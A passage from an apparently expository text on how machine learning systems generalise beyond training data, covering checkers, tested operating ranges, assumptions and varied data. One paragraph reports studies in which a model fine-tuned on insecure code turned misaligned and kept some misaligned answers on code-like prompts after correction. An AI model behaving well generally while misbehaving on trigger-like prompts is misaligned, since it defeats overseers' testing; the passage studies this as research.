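People can sometimes specify a checker, a program that accepts or rejects each answer. Deutsch's argument that nobody can specify new knowledge in advance fails where a complete check exists, as it does for a formal proof. A checker also works on answers to questions far from the training data, because it does not depend on how the system found them. But it covers only the property someone wrote it to check. A program that tests whether code runs correctly could accept insecure code. A security scanner could reject that code, but it would not check the model's medical advice. A checker also does not guarantee that the system will find an acceptable answer.

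Another option is to state the range of environments in which a system should work. D'Amour and colleagues recommend turning such expectations into explicit claims that a test could prove false. Suppose a company says that its robot can load the dishwasher in any kitchen in a certain city. If the robot succeeds in 59 kitchens chosen at random, the company can be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 5% of the city's kitchens. To lower that figure to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 kitchens without a failure. These tests wouldn't show whether the robot works in another city, and they would reveal little about how it handles a rare hazard such as a gas leak. The company also needs a way to detect when the robot has left the stated range.

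An explicit assumption about what stays fixed can allow predictions further outside the data. In the example of the ten dials, assuming that their effects add up can let a few measurements determine the output for billions of untried combinations. Assuming that a relationship is the same in every environment has a similar benefit. If the assumption is wrong, however, the predictions may be wrong almost everywhere. More measurements might reveal the error, but measurements that agree with the assumption do not prove that it holds for the remaining combinations.

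Developers can also add information that ordinary examples lack. Teney and colleagues mention data from other environments and pairs of examples that differ in only one respect. Somebody has to decide which environments or differences to include.

### Whether variety narrows the choice

If the labels are correct and the rules must fit them exactly, a new example can rule out some of the remaining rules but never add any. It narrows the choice only if those rules give it different labels. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* scores methods on how few such examples they need to learn two features separately. Each image contains a facial expression and a piece of text, which match except in a small share of "cross type" images, and methods that need fewer of these score better.

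Varied data can also make a learner more likely to learn one rule without ruling out the others. In the question experiment, Qin and colleagues gave the transformers a second task, copying statements. Most runs learned the correct rule for questions when some of those statements had a clause in the middle, such as "who doesn't sing", but none did otherwise. Copying a statement is compatible with either rule for making questions, so these examples cannot have ruled out the wrong one.

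The kind of variety mattered too. Training on more sentence structures made the transformers more likely to learn a general rule instead of memorising sequences, but clauses in the middle of sentences determined which rule they learned. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the wrong rule, variety ruled out memorisation but left two possible general rules, and the runs that settled still split between 0% and 100%.

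Adding harmless data to insecure code also left more than one rule that the model could have learned. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a misaligned model. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful conversations and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they asked for Python strings, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate for the standard questions. The extra training made misalignment much rarer, but the model could still have learned to behave well except on prompts resembling the insecure code.

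People disagree about whether such corrections can ever be enough. *Value generalisation 2*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the objection that every correction leaves new out-of-distribution problems. The reply is that a good theory of generalisation, and an algorithm based on it, would let developers test and partly prove that an AI system extends human values to new situations at least as well as a person would. Nobody has such a theory yet, and the no-free-lunch results imply that it would have to include assumptions about the world.

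However, developers may not need to reduce the candidates to one. If the physicist's wire can safely give off 30 units of heat, she needs only a reason to exclude every curve that goes above 30 at setting 3, and can leave open whether the reading there will be 9 or 24. Her readings between 0 and 1 do not give her that reason.
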